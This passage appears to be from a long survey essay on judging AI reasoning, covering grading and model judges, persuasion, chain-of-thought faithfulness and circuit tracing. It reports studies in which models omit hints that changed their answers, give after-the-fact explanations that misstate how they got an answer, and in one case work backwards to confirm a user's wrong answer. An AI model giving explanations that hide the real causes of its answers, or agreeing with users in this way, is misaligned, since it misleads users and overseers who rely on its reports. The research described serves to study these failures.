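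Errors in an answer key can also make a good derivation look bad. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used collection of very hard questions, and judged that 16 of the reference answers were wrong or made no physical sense. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) audited six physics benchmarks and found flaws in all of them, including wrong reference solutions and ambiguous questions, which led the benchmarks to substantially understate what the models could do. Marking against a wrong reference answer penalises a model that reasons correctly and rewards one that has memorised the error.

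### Grading the steps

The obvious remedy is to grade the derivation. Yeadon and colleagues asked the models to number their steps and looked for the first step where a model committed to a false claim. Trying an approach and dropping it didn't count as an error unless the model made a false claim along the way. They chose the first false step rather than the most harmful one because people would find it harder to agree on how much each error mattered.

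Even so, people often disagreed about where the error was. In a pilot with six annotators and 18 solutions, pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the answer was right and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step where the first error occurred. Often, either of two neighbouring steps could be considered the first mistake.

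Experts also overlook errors. In the Open Proof Corpus, two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. Dekoninck and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to one judge missing something, not to unclear instructions. If each judge errs independently with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so (1 − p)² + p² = 0.904, and p is about 5%. The true figure could be higher, because two judges who miss the same subtle error will agree.

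Checking steps one at a time can miss what an argument leaves out. Every statement in the original argument about 97 is true, so a grader who only looked for false statements would pass it. One version of the instructions in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tells model graders to fail a proof that misses a case, uses a theorem without checking its conditions, or proves something other than what the question asked.

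Graders can also use a rubric, which sets out in advance what a solution must contain and how many points each part is worth. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors, such as using a lemma without justifying it, that should lower the grade by a known number of points. Experts then graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. Two experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and grades within one point 85% of the time.

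To compare graders, Ospanov and colleagues mainly used a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

The agreement measure squares the gap between two grades, so giving a 7 to a proof that deserves a 3 counts as sixteen times the disagreement of giving it a 4. Perfect agreement scores 1, and chance-level agreement scores 0. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76.

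Rubrics can also mislead a grader, because a bad proof can look like what the rubric describes. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* studied the mistakes of ProofGrader, a grading system built on o3. ProofGrader gave too much credit to proofs whose sections and lemmas matched the rubric, even when the central claim was false. It also tended to treat false claims as true but unjustified, and so gave partial credit for methods that didn't work at all.

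### Models as judges

Expert graders are expensive, so researchers increasingly use models to grade other models. Dekoninck and colleagues found that GPT-5 was right 90.8% of the time when judging whether a proof was correct, about as often as their human judges. It did not have to decide how many points a proof deserved.

The models that Ospanov and colleagues tested did worse on the scale from 0 to 7. Even with a reference solution and a rubric, none reached a kappa of 0.70 by ordinary methods, and without the solution and rubric the best kappa was 0.53. When the researchers took the most common of 16 grades, Kimi K2.5 still overgraded by about two points on average, and Gemini 3 Pro by about 1.4. Gemini 3 Pro's kappa rose from 0.45 to 0.63 when the researchers asked it to defend every possible grade and then rate how fair each defence was. But this method needs a reference solution, which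 people asking a model a real question rarely have.

A reference answer can create problems too. Yeadon and colleagues gave eight model judges the physics solutions, first on their own and then with the correct final answer. With the answer, the judges caught 30 percentage points more of the solutions that had reached a wrong answer, but they were no better at finding errors in solutions that had reached the right one. The researchers scored each judge by averaging the share of flawed solutions it caught and the share of clean ones it passed. With the correct answer, the judges averaged 0.80. A program that only compared final answers would have scored 0.89, even though it would have missed all 24 flawed solutions that reached the right answer.

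They then gave seven of the judges 82 flawed solutions and told them that each solution's wrong answer was correct. The share of solutions the judges flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the real answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no answer. Claude Fable 5, the strongest judge, flagged 83% with no answer and 19% with the false one. In 177 cases, a judge working without an answer had found the exact step where the solution went wrong. When given the false answer, the judge passed the solution in 98 of those cases.

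In the reverse experiment, the researchers gave the judges error-free solutions along with a wrong answer presented as correct. The judges flagged 58 percentage points more of these solutions than when they had the real answer. In 83% of the new cases, they blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning, even though those steps were correct according to the researchers' labels.

A solution can reach a correct answer and still contain false steps, and the judges were told explicitly that a correct answer does not imply sound reasoning. We can reasonably be less suspicious of a solution when a reliable source confirms its answer, but when a judge approves a derivation after seeing the answer, its approval may be evidence of little more than that the answers match.

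Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested this with much easier mathematics. They took correct solutions and damaged the reasoning without changing the answer, by removing a necessary fact from the question, shuffling the steps, deleting a step, or replacing the argument with a circular one. Nine models saw examples of how to grade and then graded the results. A model's grade counted as correct if it gave a flawed solution less than full marks.

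OpenAI's o1, the weakest of the nine at this, was right 25.2% of the time, GPT-5 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5, the best, 83.4%. All nine solved at least 94.7% of the original problems themselves. Process reward models, which developers train to score individual steps, failed in similar ways. The researchers also tested four open models by taking flawed solutions that each model had passed and raising the final answer by 1, leaving the reasoning unchanged. Between 50% and 87% of the verdicts changed, depending on the model.

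However, some of the flawed solutions are not obviously bad. In one example, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the question is how many trucks he has. The circular solution presents the answer, 20, alongside invented principles, and GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks. But it also says that 20, when doubled to represent the cars, completes the set of 60. A reader can check that 20 + 40 = 60, so a lenient teacher might give some credit. The models did worst on solutions with a missing step, and people were close to chance on those too. How much a solution may leave out is partly a matter of convention.

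Sun and colleagues also asked 195 people to grade solutions of this kind, and the people were right 74.5% of the time. They were given only problems from the easier part of the collection, which somewhat favors them in the comparison with the models.

A proof written in a formal language avoids much of this trouble, because a program can check every step. Most reasons in medicine, law and everyday life can't be written that way.

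### Relevant considerations in law and ethics

The European Court of Human Rights publishes its reasoning along with its decisions, so researchers can grade a model's decisions and reasoning separately against the Court's. Raina and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the facts of 22 cases about freedom of expression. The Court asks four questions in such cases: whether the state interfered with the right, whether the law allowed the interference, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. Three senior law students compared the model's treatment of each question with the Court's and rated how comprehensive the model's treatment was, out of 5.

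GPT-5.4 nearly always addressed all four questions. Its average rating was 4.45 with instructions from a legal expert and 3.95 without them, but it predicted 77% of the outcomes correctly with the instructions and 82% without them, a difference of one case. Always predicting that the state had violated the right would also have scored 77%. Over 60 rated answers, the correlation between the quality of the reasoning and the correctness of the prediction was 0.08, which is practically zero.

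The study is too small to show that the two are unrelated. Even if its 60 answers were all independent, the true correlation could easily lie anywhere between about −0.2 and 0.3. Most ratings were also near the top of the scale, so they varied little. The students usually gave ratings within a point of each other, but after correcting for chance their agreement was only 0.09. Three model judges agreed with each other more, at 0.41, but their ratings matched the students' average only weakly. Raina and colleagues conclude that the model judges are consistent but not a valid substitute for people. That may be true, but the students' ratings were an unreliable standard to judge them by.

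The study's close reading of the prison case is more informative than its averages. The Court accepted that Turkey could restrict printouts and photocopies sent to prisoners because people outside could hide messages in them and prison staff could not reasonably check large numbers of pages. GPT-5.4 discussed whether the restriction was proportionate but missed this reasoning, which was central to the Court's decision. Someone using a checklist would mark the fourth question as addressed, and would need to understand the case to notice the omission.

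Moral advice raises the same difficulty, though there is usually no court judgment to compare it with. Suppose a nurse has given a patient the wrong dose, and a model advises her to tell him because he might otherwise sue the hospital. The advice is good and the risk may be real, but by that reasoning she could stay silent if he was unlikely to find out. The patient's right to know what happened to him, and his need to watch for side effects, would support telling him whether or not he was likely to find out. Testing the reason on a slightly different case reveals the problem, as testing 91 did for the argument about 97.

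Researchers can test the logical form of moral arguments more easily than their content. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote several hundred short inferences about what is obligatory or permitted. For example, if you are obliged to answer a question, you are permitted to answer it, so if you are not permitted to answer it, you are not obliged to. Even the best models they tested, which are now at least a year old, were often inconsistent on such basic inferences. Like people, the models were also influenced by whether the statements agreed with common sense. But a model that got every inference right could still give the nurse the reason about lawsuits.

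### Good reasons and persuasive reasons

The original argument about 97 would probably convince many people, since few would think of trying 7. But a reason can persuade an audience without being good, because its quality depends on how well it supports the conclusion, and the audience can misjudge that.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person arguing for it, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the topics and could win cash prizes. The AI systems shifted participants' opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

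This advantage seems to have come largely from the amount of information the AI systems gave. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

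Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Hackenburg and colleagues think this suggests that the number of claims matters whether or not they are accurate. With only 13 groups, the difference between the two figures is weak evidence for that. Participants' reports about the conversations are better evidence. People whose partner made a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think the partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). The feeling of having learned a lot was also associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

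It can be reasonable to be persuaded by the number of claims. Someone arguing for a policy often offers separate considerations, and if one turns out to be false, the others may still support the policy. Ten true and relevant considerations can therefore make a better case than two. In a derivation, by contrast, every extra step is another chance to go wrong. The participants' mistake was to give the false claims about as much weight as the true ones.

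The AI systems' effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. Forgetting a fact doesn't weaken the support it gives to a policy.

Participants had little time to check what they read. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. At 37 claims per conversation, that left about 23 seconds per claim, including time to read the message and write a reply.

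## Are the stated reasons the ones that produced the answer?

A model that says 97 is prime has almost certainly processed many lists of primes that include 97. Suppose it then gives the complete argument, that 97 isn't divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. The argument is good, but if the lists alone would have led the model to the same answer, that answer may not rest on the argument at all. The model would then resemble Lehrer's lawyer, who had a proof that his client was innocent but believed it only because of the cards.

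### When a belief rests on a reason

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to hold a belief for a particular reason. Most of the theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the basing relation are causal, meaning that you hold a belief for a reason only if the reason produces or sustains the belief. But not every cause of a belief is a reason for it. In Alvin Plantinga's example, you suddenly see Sylvia, get rattled, drop your tea and scald your leg. Seeing Sylvia helped cause your belief that your leg hurts, but it isn't your reason for believing it.

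Causal theorists have tried to exclude such cases. Kevin McCain counts only direct causes. On his account, roughly, one thing causes another if intervening to change the first would change the second in a regular way. John Turri requires the way a reason causes a belief to display one of the believer's habits of thought, such as a pattern of inference.

Marshall Swain's counterfactual theory is more permissive. He allows a belief to rest on a reason that isn't causing it, provided that the reason would have caused it if the actual causes had been missing. This lets him say that the lawyer's belief rests on the proof. If the lawyer had never consulted the cards but had still believed in his client's innocence, the proof would have convinced him. Joseph Tolliver objected with the case of a student who measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period. She could equally have calculated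 the length from the period, so Swain's theory seems to imply that her belief about the length rests on her belief about the period, which is backwards.

According to doxastic theories, a belief rests on a reason if the believer thinks that the reason is a good one for it. This condition is too easy to satisfy. For example, a cult leader might tell his follower Ezekiel that Ezekiel's belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. Ezekiel would accept this, as he accepts everything the leader says, but his other beliefs wouldn't suddenly start to rest on his belief in God. Keith Korcz combines the doxastic approach with a causal one. On his view, believing that a reason is good can make the original belief rest on it only if the reason and the original belief helped cause that belief about the reason. Ezekiel's belief about his reason came from the cult leader, so it doesn't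 meet this condition.

The doxastic theory is the hardest to apply to a model because it requires beliefs about reasons, and researchers have had trouble finding even simple beliefs inside models. If we relied on the model's statements instead, a model would pass whenever it called its reason a good one, even if it had just made the reason up. The causal and counterfactual theories are easier to apply because researchers can test whether a piece of text changes an answer without first deciding whether the model believes anything.

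### Two kinds of experiment

In one type of experiment, researchers delete or alter a step in a model's chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from a prompt P to an answer A. In faithful reasoning, the prompt influences the answer through the chain of thought C (P → C → A), while in unfaithful reasoning it influences the answer directly (P → A). If the answer stays the same however C is changed, the prompt probably influenced it directly.

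The result of deleting a written step can mislead in both directions. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of the square root of 144. A model might recall that 12 × 12 = 144 and also calculate the root, so deleting the written step "144 = 12 × 12" leaves the answer at 12. The deleted step may still have contributed to the original answer, even though the model could reach 12 without it.

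Text can also affect an answer without being a reason for it, like the sight of Sylvia. Barez and colleagues cite work by Pfau and colleagues in which meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, let models solve problems they had previously failed. Deleting the dots would presumably change some answers, even though the dots don't support them. An answer may also change only because the edited reasoning is so unlike what the model normally writes.

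The other experiment is to add something to the prompt that changes the answer, and then see whether the explanation mentions it. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint such as "the answer is C", and look for cases where the model switches to C. The mention rate is

(hint-changed answers whose explanation cites the hint) / (all hint-changed answers).

Suppose researchers put 1,000 questions to a model with and without a hint, and it switches to the hinted answer on 200 of them. If 50 of those 200 explanations mention the hint, the mention rate is 25%. The other 800 questions don't count, because the hint didn't change those answers. Some of the 200 might have changed without the hint, since a model's output is usually partly random. If asking the questions twice without a hint produces 20 such switches, the hint probably caused only about 180 of the 200. The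 mention rate would then be nearer 28%, assuming all 50 explanations that mentioned the hint were among the 180.

A low mention rate shows that the explanations leave out a cause of the answer. But a high rate doesn't show that the rest of the explanation is accurate, because a model could mention the hint and still include steps that had no effect on the answer.

### Hints, from 2023 to 2026

Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged the sample questions in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position for the real question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the explanations never mentioned the order of the options, and when the option in that position was wrong, they still gave detailed reasons for choosing it.

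Lanham and colleagues (2023) used the first kind of experiment. They cut chains of thought short or removed steps, and found that models sometimes still reached the same answer. Larger models seemed to depend less on the written reasoning, perhaps because they can do more of the reasoning without writing it down.

Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. Chen and colleagues (2025) gave two of these models explicit hints. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Chua and Evans, using different hints, found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned them 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which had no such training. The training appears to help, but DeepSeek-R1's rate differed between the two studies, so a mention rate shouldn't be generalized beyond the hints used to measure it.

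Measured faithfulness also depends on who decides what counts as a mention. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports hint tests on several families of reasoning models. One automatic grader found the models faithful 69.7% of the time, and another found them faithful 82.6% of the time. The graders differed most over hints that tested whether a model would defer to the user or stay consistent. In every family, the models were less open about hints that applied social pressure than about hints that involved breaking rules. The chains of thought also acknowledged hints that the final answers left out, so a user who sees only the final answer gets a less accurate account than one who can read the reasoning.

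*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) combines the two experiments. The researchers inserted text into models' chains of thought, which changed the outputs, and then asked the models to explain those outputs. With the most extreme insertions, the models failed to acknowledge the inserted reasoning more than 90% of the time. A chatbot's answer to "why did you say that?" is also an explanation given after the fact.

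Planted hints are artificial, and Barez and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that tests based on them can overstate unfaithfulness. Arcuschin and colleagues used no hints. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), they looked for contradictions between a model's answers to questions such as "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?". Frontier models sometimes answered yes to both. Since X and Y can't each be greater than the other, at least one of the model's two arguments must be bad, and the model more likely gave both answers because it tends to say yes than because it compared X with Y.

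### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought doesn't explain a model's answer unless someone has checked it by other means. They set four conditions for a faithful explanation:

- relevance, meaning that changing a step would change the answer;
- dependence, meaning that the answer comes from the steps and not from some unstated factor;
- completeness, meaning that the steps leave out no important cause;
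- soundness, meaning that the reasoning is correct by the standards of its subject.

Unmentioned hints violate the first three. Barez and colleagues also describe silent corrections, which violate the last. For example, a model writes that the longest side of a right-angled triangle is 16 cm instead of 13, then uses 13 to calculate the perimeter. A reader who followed the written steps would get a different answer from the model's.

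Soundness doesn't really belong on this list. Barez and colleagues call the four conditions jointly necessary, but they also admit that a model can reason incorrectly, so a faithful account of its reasoning would then be unsound. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) also notes that a chain of thought may reflect what the model relied on and still be incorrect. If a model concluded that 97 is prime after checking only 2, 3 and 5, an explanation that reported just those checks would be faithful even though the argument is incomplete.

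They think the problem is partly due to how models are built. A transformer carries out many computations at once, while text presents one step after another, so a chain of thought can describe only part of what happened. But by their own definition, an explanation only has to include the causes that matter, and the architecture alone doesn't show that models must leave those out.

Researchers often ignore the problem. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought, and 21.7% of the papers based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the reasoning accurately described the model's computation. The share was 40% among papers on medical AI, though that was only 14 papers out of 35. In the first version of their paper, from 2025, they reported that about 25% of papers treated chain of thought as a way to interpret models. They think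 people can keep using chains of thought to communicate with models or monitor them, but they want anyone who presents one as an explanation to test it first and report the result.

The main reply is that a model has to use its reasoning when it can't do the task without it. Few people can multiply two five-digit numbers in their heads, so if someone gets the right answer on paper, the working is probably how they got it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) credits this point to Emmons and colleagues and to Sydney Von Arx, who noted in 2025 that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. Hint experiments may therefore understate how often reasoning is faithful, because the hint gives the model an answer it would otherwise have to work out. On easy questions, much of the reasoning may have no effect on the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also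 cites Boppana and colleagues, who found in 2026 that models often go on writing long after they have settled on an answer.

Jia and Mu (2026) tested the reply directly in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took correct multi-step answers from small models, altered one step, cut off everything after it and made the model continue. They might change a 2 to a 7, or insert a confident claim that a wrong option was right. The model could then ignore the error, point it out and recover, or follow it to a wrong answer. The table shows the share of attempts in which the model followed the error.

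| Model | School maths problems | Exam questions in many subjects | Hard reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma's unaltered accuracy on the three sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so it followed its written reasoning more closely on the sets it found harder. The type of error doesn't seem to explain this. When Jia and Mu changed only numbers, Gemma followed the error 3.9% of the time on the school problems and 64.5% of the time on hard multi-step arithmetic. The figures for the puzzles are probably too high, though. Two people labelled a random sample of the attempts, and by their labels Gemma followed the error on the puzzles 24% of the time, compared with 44% by the automatic labels. The human figures for the exam questions and school problems were 15% and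 0%, so the order of the three sets stayed the same.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill, the only one of the three with special training in reasoning, doesn't fit the pattern well. It rarely followed errors of any kind. Its reasoning may still have influenced its answers, because a model that notices a planted mistake and corrects it has responded to the content of that step. It is hard to tell how often this happened. Jia and Mu had an automatic grader reclassify the attempts in which Gemma hadn't followed the error, using four different sets of instructions. Depending on the instructions, the grader classified between 4% and 89% of these attempts as ignoring the error.

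The experiment shows whether the written steps constrain the answer but, as Jia and Mu note, not whether they describe the model's internal computation. It also covers only models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Still, it supports the reply for tasks near the limit of what a model can do. If larger models follow the same pattern, the reply will apply to fewer everyday questions as models improve, because more of those questions will be easy for them.

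*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measured the faithfulness of answers partly by how much they depended on reasoning steps that didn't support them. Less faithful answers tended to come with more uncertainty, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80 across the models and datasets. Hard questions presumably make models less certain, so even when a model relies on its written reasoning to answer one, it may be relying on steps that don't support its answer.

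### Actions that work and explanations that don't

In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) argues for the stronger conclusion that language models' outputs systematically lack a proper basing relation. His evidence comes from two technical tasks, given mainly to Claude Opus 4.5. In each round, the model received measurements, stated a hypothesis about what was limiting performance, chose a change and was shown the result. He scored the change as a success if performance improved, and the explanation as correct if the measurement it referred to moved as the model had predicted.

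The first task was to make ten small numerical programs run faster by choosing from 12 instructions to the compiler, the software that turns a program into machine code. The model could see only rough indicators of what the processor was doing. Its actions succeeded 72% of the time, but its explanations were correct only 41% of the time. For one program, it recommended processing several numbers at once to reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor doesn't find the data it needs in its fastest memory. The program ran at most 1.3% faster, and the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.2%.

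The second task was to improve the training of a small image classifier by choosing among 24 changes to its settings. The model could see directly how training was going. Its explanations were correct 90% of the time, but its actions succeeded only 60%. In one round, it correctly blamed unstable training on a switch to a different training algorithm. It then limited the size of the updates to the classifier's weights, but the error on held-out images rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

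Chacón Sartori thinks the difference depends on how much the model can observe. With only rough indicators, it relies on rules of thumb from its training data, which often work, though the model is wrong about why. With clear measurements, it can identify the problem, but that isn't enough to determine which remedy will work. The explanations are equally fluent in both tasks, so a reader can't tell from the text which kind of failure to expect.

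The two gaps differ by 61 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 33.1 to 91.3, so the difference is unlikely to be pure chance, but its size is very uncertain. Chacón Sartori doesn't state how many observations the test used, but his figures are consistent with ten per group. The image task ran for ten rounds, and 60% and 90% correspond to six and nine out of ten. His Mann–Whitney U of 100 is also what you get from two groups of ten when every value in one group is higher than every value in the other. With only ten rounds, one different outcome would have changed a percentage by ten points. He reports more than 4,000 program runs for the first task, but each configuration ran 20 times to get stable timings, so the model made far fewer decisions than that.

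Other results in the paper are hard to reconcile with the main ones. In the compiler task, average success was 33.3% when the model could see five past rounds and 20% when it could see ten, and he doesn't explain how this fits with the 72%. When the models reasoned at greater length, the rate of mismatches between explanation and action fell from 50% to 20%, but performance did not improve. The two tasks also differ in the number of options and in how much good advice about them exists in training data. He acknowledges this and says that two tasks can show only that such a reversal is possible, not how common it is, which is hard to reconcile with the word "systematically".

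More data of the same kind wouldn't show that the model didn't base its actions on its stated reasons, because people can act on false reasons. Othello kills Desdemona because he falsely believes she was unfaithful. The model may likewise have changed the program as it did because it had written that cache misses were the problem. If so, it acted on a false hypothesis and got a good result by luck, as in Gettier's examples. Similarly, a doctor who diagnoses an illness correctly but prescribes a drug that fails still prescribed it because of the diagnosis.

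To test for basing, Chacón Sartori would have had to change the explanation and see whether the action changed. He could have replaced "cache misses" with another bottleneck before the model chose an instruction. If the model chose the same instruction regardless of the hypothesis, that would be evidence for his claim, subject to the problem of the five-legged table. The experiments that inserted text into chains of thought suggest that the choice would sometimes change. His results do support a more modest warning that a convincing explanation is weak evidence that an action will work, and that a successful action is weak evidence that the explanation is right.

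### What an unfaithful reason costs

A reason that played no part in producing an answer can still support it, though that may not be enough to justify the answer. Barez and colleagues describe a view that such reasons are still useful. For example, a model might copy a correct diagnosis from similar cases in its training data, then explain it with textbook medicine. The doctor can check the explanation against what she knows about the patient, which may help her confirm the diagnosis.

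But she can't use it to predict what the model will say about her next patient. If the model worked from the textbook principles, an unusual symptom pointing to another disease should change its diagnosis. If it copied the diagnosis from similar cases, it may give the same one again, with an equally good explanation that leaves out the symptom. The explanations in Turpin's experiment had the same defect. They discussed the content of the options, so a reader would have expected the model to choose the same option even if that option moved from B to D.

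An explanation can fail in this way just by leaving something out. *Would this change your answer?* reports cases in which a chain of thought names no wrong cause but omits an important part of the decision, so a reader still can't predict what the model will do.

How much this matters depends on what the reader has to decide. The patient with the headache needs only one answer, which the label on the box can confirm. A pharmacy deciding whether to let a chatbot answer its customers has to predict how it will answer questions nobody has asked yet. If the chatbot says no to every medicine by default, customers will go without some they could have taken, even though each refusal may come with a plausible reason.

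## Can the model's internal computation supply the justification?

The pharmacy could ignore the chatbot's explanations and ask researchers to trace how the model computes its answers. This kind of research, called mechanistic interpretability, explains a model's outputs by how its internal parts cause them. If the researchers found that the model's answer of "no" about ibuprofen depended partly on the risk of bleeding, the pharmacy would still have to ask whether that made the answer justified.

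### Tracing an answer

A model's basic computing units, called neurons, are hard to interpret because one neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues therefore train a second network to reproduce the neurons' output using many more units, called features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as Texas, and researchers label them by reading the passages that activate them most.

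Replacing the neurons with the features gives a "replacement model" that only roughly matches the original. For a small test model, the replacement and the original had the same most likely next token on 50% of the prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add correction terms that make up the difference and copy the original's attention patterns, which determine what earlier text the model uses at each point.

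They then draw an attribution graph, in which arrows show how much each active feature adds to later features and to the possible outputs. The strength of an arrow from feature s to feature t is

A = a × w,

where a is how active s is and w is the weight of the connection. If a Texas feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 towards a feature that favours saying "Austin", it adds 2 to that feature's input. A short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the weak ones. It typically cuts the number of features and other nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explained.

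Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by suppressing or amplifying a feature in the original and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. The researchers got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are from these successes.

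### Two routes to Austin

The model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

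These steps match a good argument. Dallas is in Texas and the capital of Texas is Austin, so the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin. But the graph also had a connection from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. This shortcut is probably a learned association between the two names, which is a poor reason for an answer about capitals. A model that relied on such associations could easily name San Francisco, rather than Sacramento, as the capital of the state containing Oakland.

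Lehrer's lawyer also had a good ground and a bad one, but the good one, his proof, did nothing to sustain his belief. Here both routes made the model more likely to answer "Austin", so on a causal theory the answer rests partly on each. The swap to California shows that the route through the state can outweigh the shortcut, since the word "Dallas" was still in the prompt. It doesn't show how much each route normally contributes, because the researchers chose the strength of the intervention.

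The graph also doesn't show whether the model had good grounds for linking Texas to Austin, a premise it uses. That depends on where the link came from.

### Adding without carrying

For 36 + 59, the graph had two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other used only the last digits, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. Together they gave 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

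The stated reason is a good one, but the answer didn't rest on it. The method in the graph is also good, provided the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the one nearest to such an estimate is the right answer. An estimate of 92 leads to 95, but an estimate of 101 would have led to 105. A teacher might be surprised to see a pupil add this way, but she could accept the method after checking that the estimates were accurate enough.

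The last-digit feature was also active in other settings. When the model predicted the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature for adding 6 and 9 was active, because the year before the journal's founding ends in 9. The researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

### Working backwards

In another test, the model had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. The user said he had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the graph showed that it had got this number by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers varied the suggested answer, the model's written steps led to the new answer. When asked for the square root of 64, an easy calculation, the model got 8 whatever the user suggested.

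If the angle is in radians, the true cosine is about 0.755, so 0.8 isn't far off. But the model would presumably have given 0.2 to a user who suggested 1. The user's own calculation might be some reason to accept 4, as anyone's word can be. But the model added nothing of value, because a user who wanted a second opinion got his own answer back with steps that appeared to confirm it.

The experiments with planted hints could show only that a suggestion had changed an answer. The graph shows how the suggestion changed it, but not why the model drew on the suggestion, because the method takes attention patterns as given.

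Working backwards is a sensible way to write a rhyme, but it is useless for checking a sum. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of this research, compares the cosine case with the way the model writes rhyming verse. Features for "rabbit" were already active before the model began the second line of a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, and it then wrote a line ending in that word.

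### A diagnosis and a false citation

Lindsey and colleagues also told the model about a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache, pain under the right ribs and slightly raised liver enzymes. When told it could ask about one more symptom, the model chose visual disturbances. The prompt didn't mention preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for that condition were active, and pregnancy and blood pressure had contributed most to them. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model asked about decreased appetite instead, which would fit a gallbladder problem.

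A doctor could defend the original question in the same terms. But that was a textbook case, and another graph was harder to interpret. For a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model asked about chest pain. This is an excellent question for telling heart failure from a blockage of the heart's arteries, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had compared the two conditions or only picked a symptom associated with the heart.

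A different graph explains a false answer. The model seems to have features, active by default, that favour declining a question, and others that suppress them when it recognises a name or topic. Asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers, it answered that it couldn't name one with confidence. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a better-known researcher, it named a famous paper that he didn't write, because his name had activated some of the features that suppress declining. Recognising someone's name is a bad reason to think you know what he has written, and a user who learned that the answer rested on this recognition would have an undercutting defeater for the citation.

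### Neurons as reasons

In these cases, people read the graph and decided whether the route was good. In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) try to find reasons in the network by calculation. They build on a theory by Leitgeb in which reasons add up as physical forces do. They give each neuron a "reasons vector", a list of its activations in sample situations, and then calculate how strongly the neuron "speaks for" a claim.

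The calculation starts with a probability for each situation, multiplies it by e raised to the neuron's activation there, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The strength with which the neuron speaks for a claim is

½ ln (odds of the claim afterwards / odds of the claim before).

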